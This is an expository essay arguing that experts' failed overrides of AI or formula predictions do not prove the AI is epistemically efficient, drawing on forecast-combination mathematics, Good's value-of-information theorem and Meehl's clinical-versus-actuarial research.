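# Why Failed Expert Overrides Need Not Mean an AI System Is Epistemically Efficient

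## What a failed override shows and what efficiency claims

Employers, hospitals, courts and retailers often give their staff a computer's prediction about a case and leave the final decision to a person. An override occurs when that person replaces the AI system's prediction or recommendation with their own. Researchers have measured the results of overrides in many settings, and quite often the overrides made things worse. But an expert can know something useful about a case and still use it badly, so these failures do not by themselves show that the AI system is "epistemically efficient" relative to the experts it advises. That term, from writing on AI safety, means here that the experts' judgment has nothing left to contribute.

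Expert overrides clearly failed in hiring for low-skilled service jobs. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for applicants. An algorithm turned the answers into a score of green (best), yellow or red (worst), and recruiters saw the score but could hire whom they liked. The firms cared a great deal about turnover, since the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first few weeks in paid training. The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired one applicant while another in the same pool with a better score went unhired. On average, recruiters made 22% of the exceptions open to them. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job spells about 6% shorter.

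Some applicants whom recruiters passed over got a job at the same firm in a later month, which allows a more direct comparison. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than those reds. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, and that estimate is noisy. The data do not include job offers, so in a few apparent exceptions the green applicant may have declined an offer, but the pattern held in pools with plenty of greens.

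Hoffman and colleagues concluded from these failed overrides that recruiters often overrule the test because of bias or error, "not only because they have superior private information". That wording leaves open the possibility that recruiters sometimes do have such information. The study did not test whether recruiters' interview impressions and the test score together predicted tenure better than the score alone.

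Results of this kind are common. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews experiments in which people discounted accurate algorithmic advice and relied on inaccurate advice, and concludes that people are typically wrong about when to depart from an algorithm. If so, a firm has good reason to restrict overrides, but not necessarily to stop listening to its recruiters.

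### What epistemic efficiency means

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, defines epistemic efficiency in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. An AI system is epistemically efficient relative to a person or group, in a given domain, if they cannot predict the direction of its errors. Its estimates may still be badly wrong. Yudkowsky's example is a superintelligent AI's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. The estimate is unlikely to be exact, but a person who believes it is 10% too high should distrust that belief, because the AI could use the same reasoning to find the error and correct it.

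Yudkowsky's main analogy is with prices in heavily traded stock markets. Everyone may see in hindsight that a share price was far too high, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a month ahead which large companies' shares will move by 10% and in which direction. Yudkowsky thinks people should be at least as sceptical of a claim to out-predict an efficient AI as an economist would be of an uncle's boasts about his profits on General Motors stock. Aswath Damodaran's textbook chapter *Market Efficiency* defines an efficient market as one where the price is an unbiased estimate of true value, so deviations can be large as long as they are random and unrelated to anything investors can observe.

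In symbols, let f be the AI's prediction, Y the outcome, and H whatever the observer knows or believes about the case. The AI is efficient relative to that observer when

E[Y − f | f, H] = 0,

which means that its errors average out to zero in every group of cases the observer could single out. Now suppose somebody replaces f with another prediction g, worked out from f and H in any way at all. Under squared error,

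E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − f)²] + E[(g − f)²].

The cross term vanishes because the AI's error averages zero given everything that went into g. Every departure from f therefore reduces accuracy by an amount that grows with the square of the departure. Conversely, if the errors don't average zero in some group of cases that the observer can recognise, adding that group's average error to f improves the predictions.

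The market analogy is weaker when it comes to new information. Prices absorb information because people who know something trade on it. As Damodaran puts it, markets do not become efficient automatically; investors hunting for bargains make them so. A hospital's risk score has no equivalent process. If a nurse notices that a patient has turned grey since the last blood test, the score does not change unless somebody has built a way to enter that fact. Yudkowsky's argument about the hydrogen atoms covers reasoning, which a strong enough AI can reproduce, but not contextual information, meaning facts about a case that the human can see and that nobody gave to the AI.

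One reader of the Arbital entry argued that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything because it would correct any bias it knew of and is by definition better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. The argument depends entirely on the second premise, which is hard to accept when a person has seen something that the AI has not.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

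Arguments from failed overrides to efficiency tend to slide between these:

- The AI system is more accurate than the expert.
- This expert's overrides lower the accuracy of the final predictions.
- No person or institution, using any rule, could improve the AI system's predictions.

Efficiency relative to humanity is the claim about every person, institution and rule. It can be false even when both claims about this one expert are true. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of returning to hospital, and 30 of them do return. Their doctor noticed something worrying in 20 of the patients. Ten of those 20 return, compared with 20 of the other 80, so the doctor's worry is informative, separating patients with a 50% risk from those with a 25% risk. But the doctor overreacts and replaces the model's forecast with 95% for all 20. This raises the mean squared error of the forecasts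 from 0.21 to 0.2425, so the model is more accurate than the doctor and the overrides do harm. However, a clerk who recorded the doctor's worries and changed the forecasts to 50% for those 20 patients and 25% for the rest would cut the error to 0.20, so the model is not efficient relative to humanity.

The general version follows from definitions in Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They measure the value of a signal by the largest cut in expected loss that anyone could get from using it optimally, and they count any shortfall from the optimum as a behavioural penalty. Their own question is what the AI adds to the human, but the definitions work just as well the other way round. Write v(A) for the value of the AI's prediction alone and v(A, H) for the value of the prediction and the human's judgment together. The difference between them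 is the value of the human's residual information: what the judgment says about the outcome beyond what the AI's prediction already says. An expert with the last word does worse than the AI alone exactly when

penalty > v(A, H) − v(A).

If the AI is efficient relative to this expert, the right-hand side is zero. A failed override shows only that the left-hand side is larger than the right. For the doctor above, the penalty was 0.0425 and the information was worth 0.01, so the override failed even though the right-hand side was above zero.

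*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) likewise illustrates how an expert can predict poorly and still add information. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) applies this point to organisations deciding how far to automate a task. They often need to know whether human judgment can improve the best algorithm they could feasibly deploy, and they can't learn this by comparing the average accuracy of humans and algorithms.

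Economists have had a similar argument about markets. In a debate with Burton Malkiel reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Richard Thaler accused defenders of efficient markets of a logical fallacy. He largely agreed that prices are hard to predict and that it is hard to make money, but he denied that prices must therefore be right. A single trader's loss is even weaker evidence that prices are right, because an investor who bets too much on a sound tip can go broke even when the price was wrong.

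Residual information may not change any decision. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) paired a chest X-ray classifier with five radiologists, whose readings improved its probability estimates considerably. The researchers set the penalties for error so that acting on a finding was worthwhile only above a probability of five in six. In the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the reading left the best action unchanged about 97% of the time. An AI system can therefore fall short of efficiency even when a second opinion is not worth paying for.

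### Efficient relative to whom

Efficiency is always relative to an observer. Damodaran notes that a market can be efficient for some investors and not for others, and he describes Eugene Fama's classification of markets by what their prices already reflect: past prices only, all public information, or private information too. Under Malkiel's 1992 definition, which Franzoni (2026) quotes in lecture slides, a market is efficient with respect to a piece of information if revealing it would not change prices. This is close to a test, and the equivalent for an AI system would be to add the doctor's opinion to its inputs, refit it, and see whether its predictions improve.

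The observer can also be an organisation, which can combine judgments in ways that no single judge can. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written medical cases that physicians had also diagnosed. The models' pooled answers were more accurate than those of 85% of the physicians, so a typical physician who overruled the pool would probably have made its answers worse. But when the researchers merged the ranked lists of diagnoses, weighting each source by its accuracy on a separate set of cases, adding even one physician to the pool raised its accuracy.

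The gain came from physicians and models making different errors. When one of the models left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had listed it in 30 to 38% of cases, depending on the model. Everyone had read the same text, so the physicians were not drawing on extra facts about the patient. Current models are much stronger than those five and may leave physicians less to add, but observers would still differ in how well they could predict the pool's errors. A lone physician, with no record of how often their disagreements with the pool had proved right, had little means of predicting those errors, while a research team with some 40,000 recorded diagnoses could do so.

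### Four explanations of a failed override

The human may have no residual information. Recruiters' hunches about applicants might be noise, or a vaguer version of what the test had already measured. In either case the AI is efficient relative to them, and no rule for using their opinions will improve its predictions.

The human may also have residual information but weigh it badly, as the doctor with the 95% forecasts did. Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, especially after seeing it err. Automation bias means giving an automated system's advice too much weight. Correlation neglect means treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it rests partly on facts the human has already counted. For example, a doctor alarmed by a lab result might grow more alarmed at a high risk score based on the same result.

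If overrides fail because people give the wrong weight to the AI's prediction and their own judgment, a better combination rule should help even if nobody learns anything new about the case. A combination rule is any procedure for turning the two into one final prediction, such as overriding or weighted averaging, where the weights depend on how accurate each source is and how far their errors coincide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two rules on ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. Under the first, people saw the AI's advice and then decided, and they adopted correct advice that contradicted their first opinion only 34% of the time. Under the second, the person and the AI judged separately, and a second person who couldn't see the AI's answer broke any tie. The second rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about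 4.5 percentage points overall. Some of that gain may come from the second person, who was needed in 22 to 49% of cases. Where the AI alone had been more accurate than the people it advised, the second rule narrowed its lead but didn't eliminate it.

A third possibility is that the human has useful information on some cases but also overrides the system on others. Kesavan and Kushwaha, in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. The overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for parts with growing sales and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Banning overrides would have helped this retailer, and limiting them to the growing products would presumably have helped it more. People do sometimes choose better than these merchants did when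 to override. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk tool when the displayed score was incorrect, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Finally, the information may exist without the records needed to learn a good rule for using it. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers yes-or-no predictions from several calibrated sources, meaning that events a source rates at 70% happen 70% of the time. It proves that any strategy guaranteed to do no worse than the least accurate source must essentially always follow the same source, departing from it only when another is completely certain. To do better, an organisation has to learn how the sources' judgments relate to one another, most naturally from past cases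 that record each source's judgment and the outcome. Such records are often thin. Even Zöller and colleagues gave all their physicians one shared weight, because many had diagnosed only one case or a few. A clinic with a single cardiologist and fifty recorded disagreements with its software may be unable to distinguish the cardiologist's skill from luck. For now, it might do best to follow the software while continuing to record the cardiologist's judgments.

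## How the best combination uses a weaker forecaster

A weaker forecaster's potential to improve an AI system's predictions depends less on their own accuracy than on how strongly their errors correlate with the AI's. The best weight to give their forecasts is often small and must be estimated from data.

### Why an ideal reasoner never loses by looking

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. A man betting on a horse may know only that the champion jockey will ride it, or he may know a great deal about the race. On the theory Ayer was attacking, each body of evidence gives its own correct probability, so it was unclear why the bettor should use the better-informed one. At least three people had already worked out versions of an answer, as Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024):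 Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and Leonard Savage in 1954. The best-known version is a 1967 note in which I. J. Good proved that a rational person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing.

The proof takes a few lines. Let g(k, j) be the probability that the evidence comes out as k, multiplied by the expected payoff of act j when it does. A person who ignores the evidence has to choose one act for every k, and can expect at best maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j). A person who looks first can choose a different act for each k, and can expect Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j). Since the second person is free to choose the same act every time,

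Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

The two sides are equal only if a single act is best however the evidence comes out.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain is a loss of 100, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50, and the other two outcomes have no loss, so the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above one in three. If a weather app gives 30%, the best choice is to leave the umbrella at home, with an expected loss of 30. Suppose a neighbour also looks at the sky and shakes her head on a third of the days when the app gives 30%. It rains on 60% of the days when she does and on 15% of the others. Taking the umbrella only when she shakes her head reduces the expected loss to about 17. But if the chance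 of rain were 32% when she shook her head and 29% when she didn't, it would be best to leave the umbrella at home either way, so her opinion would have no value for this decision.

The proof assumes that looking at the evidence is free and doesn't change the facts. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The reasoner must also know that they will update correctly on what they see and then choose the best act. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst act. Few real experts do that, but a doctor who overreacts to a worrying sign breaks the same assumption. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false even for rational people, and that the sound advice is to make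 one's act depend on the answer to a question.

### The value of the human's information

Good's theorem can be applied to a reasoner who already has the AI's prediction and receives the human's judgment as extra evidence. It implies that the value of the human's residual information, v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A), cannot be negative. Efficiency means that this value is zero.

Amin and colleagues prove an exact relation between this value and what happens in practice. Like their definitions, it works in either direction. Let f* be the best prediction anyone could make from the AI's output alone, g* the best from the AI's output and the human's judgment together, and g the final prediction that somebody actually makes. Under squared error,

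E[(Y − f*)²] − E[(Y − g)²] = v(H | A) − E[(g* − g)²].

The left-hand side is the improvement over the AI. The right-hand side is the value of the human's information minus a penalty for misusing it. The penalty is the average squared distance between the actual prediction and the ideal one. For an ideal combiner the penalty is zero, so it never does worse than the AI. The same relation holds for a wider family of measures, the Bregman losses, which includes the logarithmic score that forecasters often use for probabilities.

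The baseline is f*, which may differ from the AI's raw output f. If a hospital's risk score is ten points too high for every patient, a clerk can subtract ten points without consulting a doctor, so a doctor who makes the same correction gets no credit for it. The raw score is inefficient relative to anyone who knows about the error, but that doesn't show whether doctors can distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

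A human's accuracy working alone is a poor guide to v(H | A). Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, using separate evidence. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If so, neither the doctor's opinion nor the AI's would ever change a patient's treatment on its own. But when both flag a patient, the chance of disease is 83.1%.

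### The best weight on a weaker forecaster

For numerical forecasts, the best combination has a simple formula. Let the AI's forecast f miss the outcome by a = Y − f and the human's forecast h miss it by b = Y − h. Suppose that both are unbiased, meaning that each miss averages zero, and that the misses have standard deviations sA and sH and correlation r. If the human gets weight w and the AI gets 1 − w, the combined forecast misses by (1 − w)a + wb, and its mean squared error is

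(1 − w)²sA² + w²sH² + 2w(1 − w)r·sA·sH.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight on the human:

w* = (sA² − r·sA·sH) / (sA² + sH² − 2r·sA·sH).

The denominator is the variance of the disagreement, h − f, and the numerator is the covariance between that disagreement and the AI's miss. So w* is the slope from regressing the AI's past misses on the human's past disagreements with it. If the AI is efficient relative to this human, the disagreements don't predict its misses and the slope is zero.

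J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published the formula in 1969, in the paper that started the study of forecast combination. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the 1969 paper's opening example, which compares two sets of monthly forecasts of the miles airline passengers flew in 1953. One method had a mean squared error of 196 and the other 188, but a plain average of their forecasts had 150. The two methods' errors had a correlation of about 0.55, and in several months they had opposite signs. In July, for example, one method was 24 too high and the other 10 too low.

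Even the average was not efficient. Liu and Vasnev noticed that its errors tended to persist from one month to the next, so anyone who kept last month's figures could have predicted their direction. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new forecast reduced the mean squared error to 103, a larger improvement than the original combination had made.

The two airline methods were about equally good. For an example with a clearly weaker human, take sA = 1, sH = 2 and r = 0, with normally distributed errors, and suppose outcomes vary so widely that past averages don't help forecast them. The formula then gives w* = 1/5, and under these assumptions no other way of combining the two forecasts is more accurate than a weighted average with this weight. Including the human's forecast at this weight reduces the mean squared error by 0.2, from 1 to 0.8. Using a different weight w adds 5(w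 − 1/5)² to the error, where 5 is the variance of the disagreements between the two forecasters.

| Final prediction | Weight on the human | Penalty | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Best combination | 1/5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Plain average | 1/2 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| Human alone | 1 | 3.20 | 4.00 |

Giving the person's forecast any weight between zero and two fifths makes the combined forecast more accurate than the AI's alone. Moving the AI's forecast a quarter of the way towards the person's therefore improves it, while moving it halfway makes it worse.

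In this example, replacing the AI's forecast with the human's is worse on average at every size of disagreement, and the harm grows with the disagreement. A large disagreement suggests that something has gone wrong, usually with the human's forecast. When the forecasts are a distance d apart, the AI's mean squared error is 0.8 + d²/25 and the human's is 0.8 + 16d²/25. If the AI forecasts 100 and the human 105, the AI's mean squared error is 1.8 and the human's is 16.8. The human is closer to the truth in about one in twenty such cases, but no one can identify those cases in advance from the two forecasts alone.

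A researcher who compared this person's overrides with the forecasts they replaced would find that the overrides were less accurate on average at every size of disagreement. Yet the AI's error is predictable, because the outcome falls on average one fifth of the way from the AI's forecast to the human's. When the AI forecasts 100 and the human 105, for example, the outcome averages 101. The AI is therefore not efficient relative to this human, even though the human would be wrong to overrule it.

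### Errors in common

The human's forecast helps less if the human and the AI tend to err in the same direction. With sA = 1 and sH = 2 still, raising the correlation to r = 0.25 reduces the best weight on the human to one eighth, and the mean squared error is 0.94. At r = 0.5 the best weight is zero, because the human's forecast is then equivalent to the AI's with random noise added.

Clemen and Winkler (1986) trace positively correlated errors to shared information, and a model by Amin and colleagues quantifies the link. Each forecaster averages equally noisy cues about the outcome, drawn from a common pool. If an AI has 20 cues and a human has 5, their errors are in the ratio of 1 to 2, as in the example. If they share k cues, their errors have a correlation of k/10. When the AI has all five of the human's cues, the correlation is 0.5 and the best weight on the human's forecast is zero,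 but that weight is positive if the human has even one cue that the AI lacks.

The weaker forecaster's weight is negative when r is above 0.5. Someone who averages their cues sensibly can't reach so high a correlation, because they can't share more cues with the AI than they have. But a sales manager who sees the same trend as the AI and exaggerates it can. At r = 0.8, when the AI's forecast is too high by 1, the manager's is too high by 1.6 on average, so a forecast from the manager well above the AI's is a sign that both are too high. The best weight is −1/3, so if the AI forecasts 100 and the manager 106, the best prediction is 98. Using the manager's forecast this way lowers the mean squared error to 0.8, as much as an independent adviser with errors as large as the manager's would. The manager's forecast is therefore useful, even though replacing the AI's forecast with it, or moving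 the AI's forecast towards it, would make the prediction worse.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the best weights on two forecasts both lie between zero and one only if the correlation of their errors is below the ratio of the smaller error size to the larger. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. In *Too similar to combine?*, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) grant that this habit has merits but point out that it isn't optimal.

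Ignoring the correlation can make the combined forecast worse, even with a careful formula. At r = 0.5, assuming independence would give the human a weight of one fifth and raise the mean squared error from 1 to 1.12. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and economists have measured it among radiologists.

A weight of zero shows only that the person adds nothing to a weighted average. If the errors aren't normally distributed, another rule might still extract useful information from the person's forecasts. For example, a nurse might repeat a risk score with random changes for most patients, but be right whenever she puts the risk 30 points above it. A single weight for all her disagreements could miss the value of those large ones.

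### Better probabilities, same decision

With yes-or-no outcomes, human information can improve a forecast without changing the most likely answer. Suppose a calibrated AI gives a 90% chance of "yes", or odds of 9 to 1. A human has evidence that turns up three times as often when the answer is "no" as when it is "yes". If that evidence is independent of the AI's, given the true answer, the odds fall to 3 to 1 and the right probability is 75%. The forecast has moved by 15 points, but "yes" is still the more likely answer.

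Over many cases, the person who overrides the AI does badly. Suppose the AI gives "yes" a 90% probability in 1,000 cases, and 900 of them turn out to be "yes". Suppose also that the human's evidence points to the right answer three times in four, whichever answer is true. It then points to "no" in 300 cases: 225 of the true "yes" cases and 75 of the true "no" cases. If the human switched the answer to "no" in all 300, they would correct 75 mistakes and make 225 new ones.

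The best combination instead lowers the probability to 75% in those 300 cases and raises it to about 96% in the other 700. Its answer is still "yes" every time, like the AI's, so it gets the same 900 right. But the mean squared error of the probabilities falls from 0.09 to 0.08, so counting only right answers would miss what the human added.

Whether the improvement matters in practice depends on the decision. A surgeon who operates when the chance of benefit is above one half would treat all 1,000 patients with or without the human's evidence. One who requires 80%, because the operation is dangerous, would use that evidence to spare 300 of them the operation. Because it is often unclear how much harm each kind of error does, Guo and colleagues extend their measure of information to every proper scoring rule, meaning any rule that rewards people for stating the probability they actually believe.

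### Learning the weight from records

An organisation has to estimate the formula's inputs, sA, sH and r, from past cases, and errors in those estimates reduce the gain. J. P. Dickinson proved in 1975 that a combination using the true best weights is never worse than any of the forecasts that go into it. Claeskens and colleagues show that estimated weights can produce a combination worse than one of the original forecasts. If the estimate of w is unbiased and independent of the new forecasts, the extra error is the variance of the estimate multiplied by the variance of the disagreement.

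The number of past cases needed depends heavily on how much the human forecast can add to the AI's. In the worked example with r = 0, an organisation that estimated w by regression would need more than six cases before it could expect to beat the AI alone. With r = 0.4, the best weight is only 0.06 and would cut the mean squared error by about 1%, so the organisation would need more than 86 cases. With 50, the fitted rule would on average do slightly worse than the AI alone, even though the human forecast does add information. If r were exactly 0.5, fitting a weight would increase the error on average however long the record, though by less as the record grew.

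The best weights for two forecasters who nearly always agree are especially hard to estimate, because the estimates depend on a few small disagreements. Radchenko and colleagues find that negative weights occur mostly when forecasts are highly correlated and about equally accurate, and that the estimated weights then vary widely from sample to sample. So a negative estimate might mean that the expert is a useful contrary indicator, or it might be due to chance.

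Economists have struggled for decades to explain why simple averages of forecasts so often beat combinations with estimated, supposedly optimal weights, a problem they call the forecast combination puzzle. Claeskens and colleagues explain that estimating the weights adds error, which a simple average avoids. Liu and Vasnev find that correcting for persistent errors makes the estimated combinations competitive again, at least in a long-running survey of American economic forecasters.

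The plain average is less attractive when one forecaster is much better than the other. With independent errors, it beats the AI alone only if the human's errors are less than about 1.7 times as large as the AI's. In the worked example they are twice as large, and averaging raises the mean squared error by a quarter. Another suggestion, which Claeskens and colleagues take from Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, is to estimate only the size of each forecaster's errors and ignore the correlation. That makes the weights steadier, but it gives too much weight to an expert who reads the same files as the AI. An organisation with few records and a strong AI might do better to start by giving the expert zero weight and raise it only as evidence accumulates.

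The same problem affects any attempt to measure what the human adds. Guo and colleagues fit one model that predicts the outcome from the AI's prediction alone and another that also uses the human's decision. They choose the best action under each model and compare the payoffs. Both models need to be tested on cases that weren't used to fit them. Otherwise the human will tend to look useful whether they are or not, because adding even random coin tosses to a regression improves its fit to the cases it was fitted on.

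### What no rule can guarantee

Without any joint records, an organisation might hope for a rule that is at least safe. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg, rules this out under the following conditions:

- Every case has a yes-or-no outcome, and two or more forecasters each give a probability of "yes".
- Each forecaster is calibrated when taken alone.
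- A fixed rule, with no element of chance, turns those probabilities into a single answer of "yes" or "no" and uses nothing else.
- The score is the share of answers that are right.
- The rule must do at least as well as the least accurate forecaster, whatever the joint distribution of cases, forecasts and outcomes.

A rule passes only if it always follows the same forecaster and settles every 50% forecast the same way, except when another forecaster gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

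A small example shows how a reasonable rule can fail. An AI and a doctor assess 17 patients in one ward:

| Patients | AI's probability of illness | Doctor's probability of illness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 40% | healthy |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | ill |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | ill |

The AI and the doctor are both calibrated. Of the 15 patients to whom the AI gives an 80% chance of being ill, 12 are ill, and of the 5 to whom the doctor gives 40%, 2 are ill. In a second ward of 17, the numbers are the same, but the AI's and the doctor's probabilities are swapped. Suppose the hospital averages the two probabilities and calls a patient ill if the result is above 50%. The six healthy patients in the two wards each get an average of 60%, so the hospital wrongly calls them all ill. The AI or the doctor alone would make only five mistakes.

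Anybody with the records of both wards could classify all 34 patients correctly, because they would see that every patient with one 80% and one 40% was healthy. The AI's 80% is accurate across all the patients who receive it, but none of those patients whom the doctor gives 40% is ill. So the theorem limits what an organisation can guarantee before it knows how the two sets of judgments are related, but it does not show that either forecaster's judgment is worthless.

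For the same reason, high confidence isn't enough to justify an override under the theorem. A doctor's 95% forecasts may be well calibrated across all her patients but far too high for those on whom the AI disagrees. Only certainty justifies an override, because a well-calibrated forecaster who is certain is never wrong, whatever the AI reports. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg therefore suggest one workable division of labour, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

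Groups often predict better than their members, and the three researchers attribute this to conditions that the theorem leaves out. Majority votes work well when voters' errors are independent, but nobody can ensure this when a doctor and an AI may have read the same chart. Other methods learn from past cases whom to trust and when. Error correlation also determines whether gains from combining forecasts can be guaranteed when the AI's quality is unknown, according to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026).

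The choice of score matters too. If the hospital reports probabilities and measures squared error, a plain average never does worse than the less accurate forecaster. This guarantee is weak when the AI is much more accurate than the human. In the example with normal errors, it ensures only that the combined forecast has a mean squared error no higher than the human's 4, while the AI alone has 1.

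## The long record of experts losing to formulas

The best evidence that experts have little to add to a good formula comes from psychology, where researchers have compared the two since the 1920s. The formula has nearly always done at least as well, often even when the experts had more information. This record counts against letting experts overrule formulas, but most of the studies measured which was more accurate, and a less accurate expert can still have residual information.

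### Meehl's case for the formula

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the case for formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He distinguished the kind of data from the method of combining them. A nurse's note can go into an equation just as a test score can, and a clinician can weigh test scores informally. Meehl asked which method predicts better from the same facts on questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

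*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the early comparisons. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 Illinois parolees, scoring each man by how many of 21 favourable factors he had. Prison psychiatrists did about as well as this crude count at predicting which men would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

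Meehl found about 20 such studies by 1954, and the formula had equalled or beaten the clinicians in all of them. In the 1990s William Grove led a review of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, in which the experts included doctors, social workers and parole boards. Grove and Meehl reported the first results in 1996, counting a win only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won in 64 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), the full publication, reclassified one of the formula's wins as a tie, making the count 63 wins, 65 ties and 8 losses for the formula. More experienced clinicians did hardly any better against the formula than beginners.

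The formula never had more data than the clinicians in the reviewed studies, and in most it had less. Grove and Meehl therefore attribute the eight clinical wins partly to chance and partly to the clinicians' extra data. They looked for a field where clinicians might usefully specialise and found none. This is strong evidence against letting clinicians decide alone. But if the extra data did help in some of those eight studies, the formula wasn't efficient relative to those clinicians.

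Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. That is a good reason to prefer the formula if the hospital can use only one of them. But ties are the most promising results for someone hoping to combine the two. Grove and Meehl note that clinicians and formulas usually disagree in a sizeable percentage of cases, so when they are equally accurate they must often be wrong about different people. Averaging their predictions can then help, as it did with the two airline forecasts.

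Clinicians often protested that they already used both formulas and their own judgment. Grove and Meehl replied that when an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject him. The school must make one decision, but it can first adjust the equation's forecast in light of the committee's opinion. Grove and Meehl allowed that a formula might improve if it included the kinds of data clinicians claim to have used. Their argument was about which method to follow now, given the current formula.

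Clinicians' observations can be useful inputs to a formula. In 1941 Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatric judgments, some as speculative as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the right outcome category, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The comparison doesn't isolate how much the psychiatric judgments contributed to the scale's accuracy, but it suggests that the staff did worse at least partly because they combined what they knew poorly.

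### Why the formula wins when everyone has the same facts

Recht argues that the formula wins almost by definition under Meehl's rules. Suppose that the clinician and the formula both see the same recorded facts x about each patient, and that a share q of the patients with those facts will relapse. If somebody gives all of these patients a probability p of relapse, the mean squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

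The best choice is p = q, the group's actual relapse rate. A clinician who sees only x can match this but can't improve on it, and a formula fitted to enough past cases will come close to it. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because choosing how to score the predictions determines the best way to make them.

This argument explains why the record is so one-sided, but it depends on the assumption that the clinician knows nothing relevant beyond x, so it can't show that clinicians lack contextual information. It also depends on past rates still holding. Recht notes that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy as populations change, and that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades. A doctor who knows that a score predates a new treatment could predict the direction of its errors without knowing anything special about the patient.

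### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice contextual information that a formula could not. In his famous example, an actuarial table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A clinician who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the table and predict that he will stay at home.

He also thought the example unusually favourable to the clinician. In a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he pointed out that a fracture is an objective fact, that it will almost certainly keep someone from going to the cinema, and that nobody needs a disputed theory of personality to see why. A therapist who overrules a suicide-risk table because of a patient's dreams has none of these advantages. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians left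 to themselves find too many exceptions, and so overturn more of the formula's correct predictions than its wrong ones.

This can happen even when the clinician spots every real exception. Suppose the professor goes to the cinema on 900 of 1,000 Fridays and has a broken leg on 10 of the others. The clinician predicts that he will stay at home on those 10 Fridays and on 90 more when he looks tired, though tiredness doesn't affect whether he goes.

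| Rule | Correct predictions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the table | 900 |
| Follow the clinician's overrides | 836 |
| Override only for a broken leg | 910 |

The clinician corrects 18 of the table's mistakes, 8 of them by luck, and introduces 82 new ones. Dawes, Faust and Meehl suggested that clinicians might outperform the formula by overriding it more sparingly, but said that nobody had studied the idea properly.

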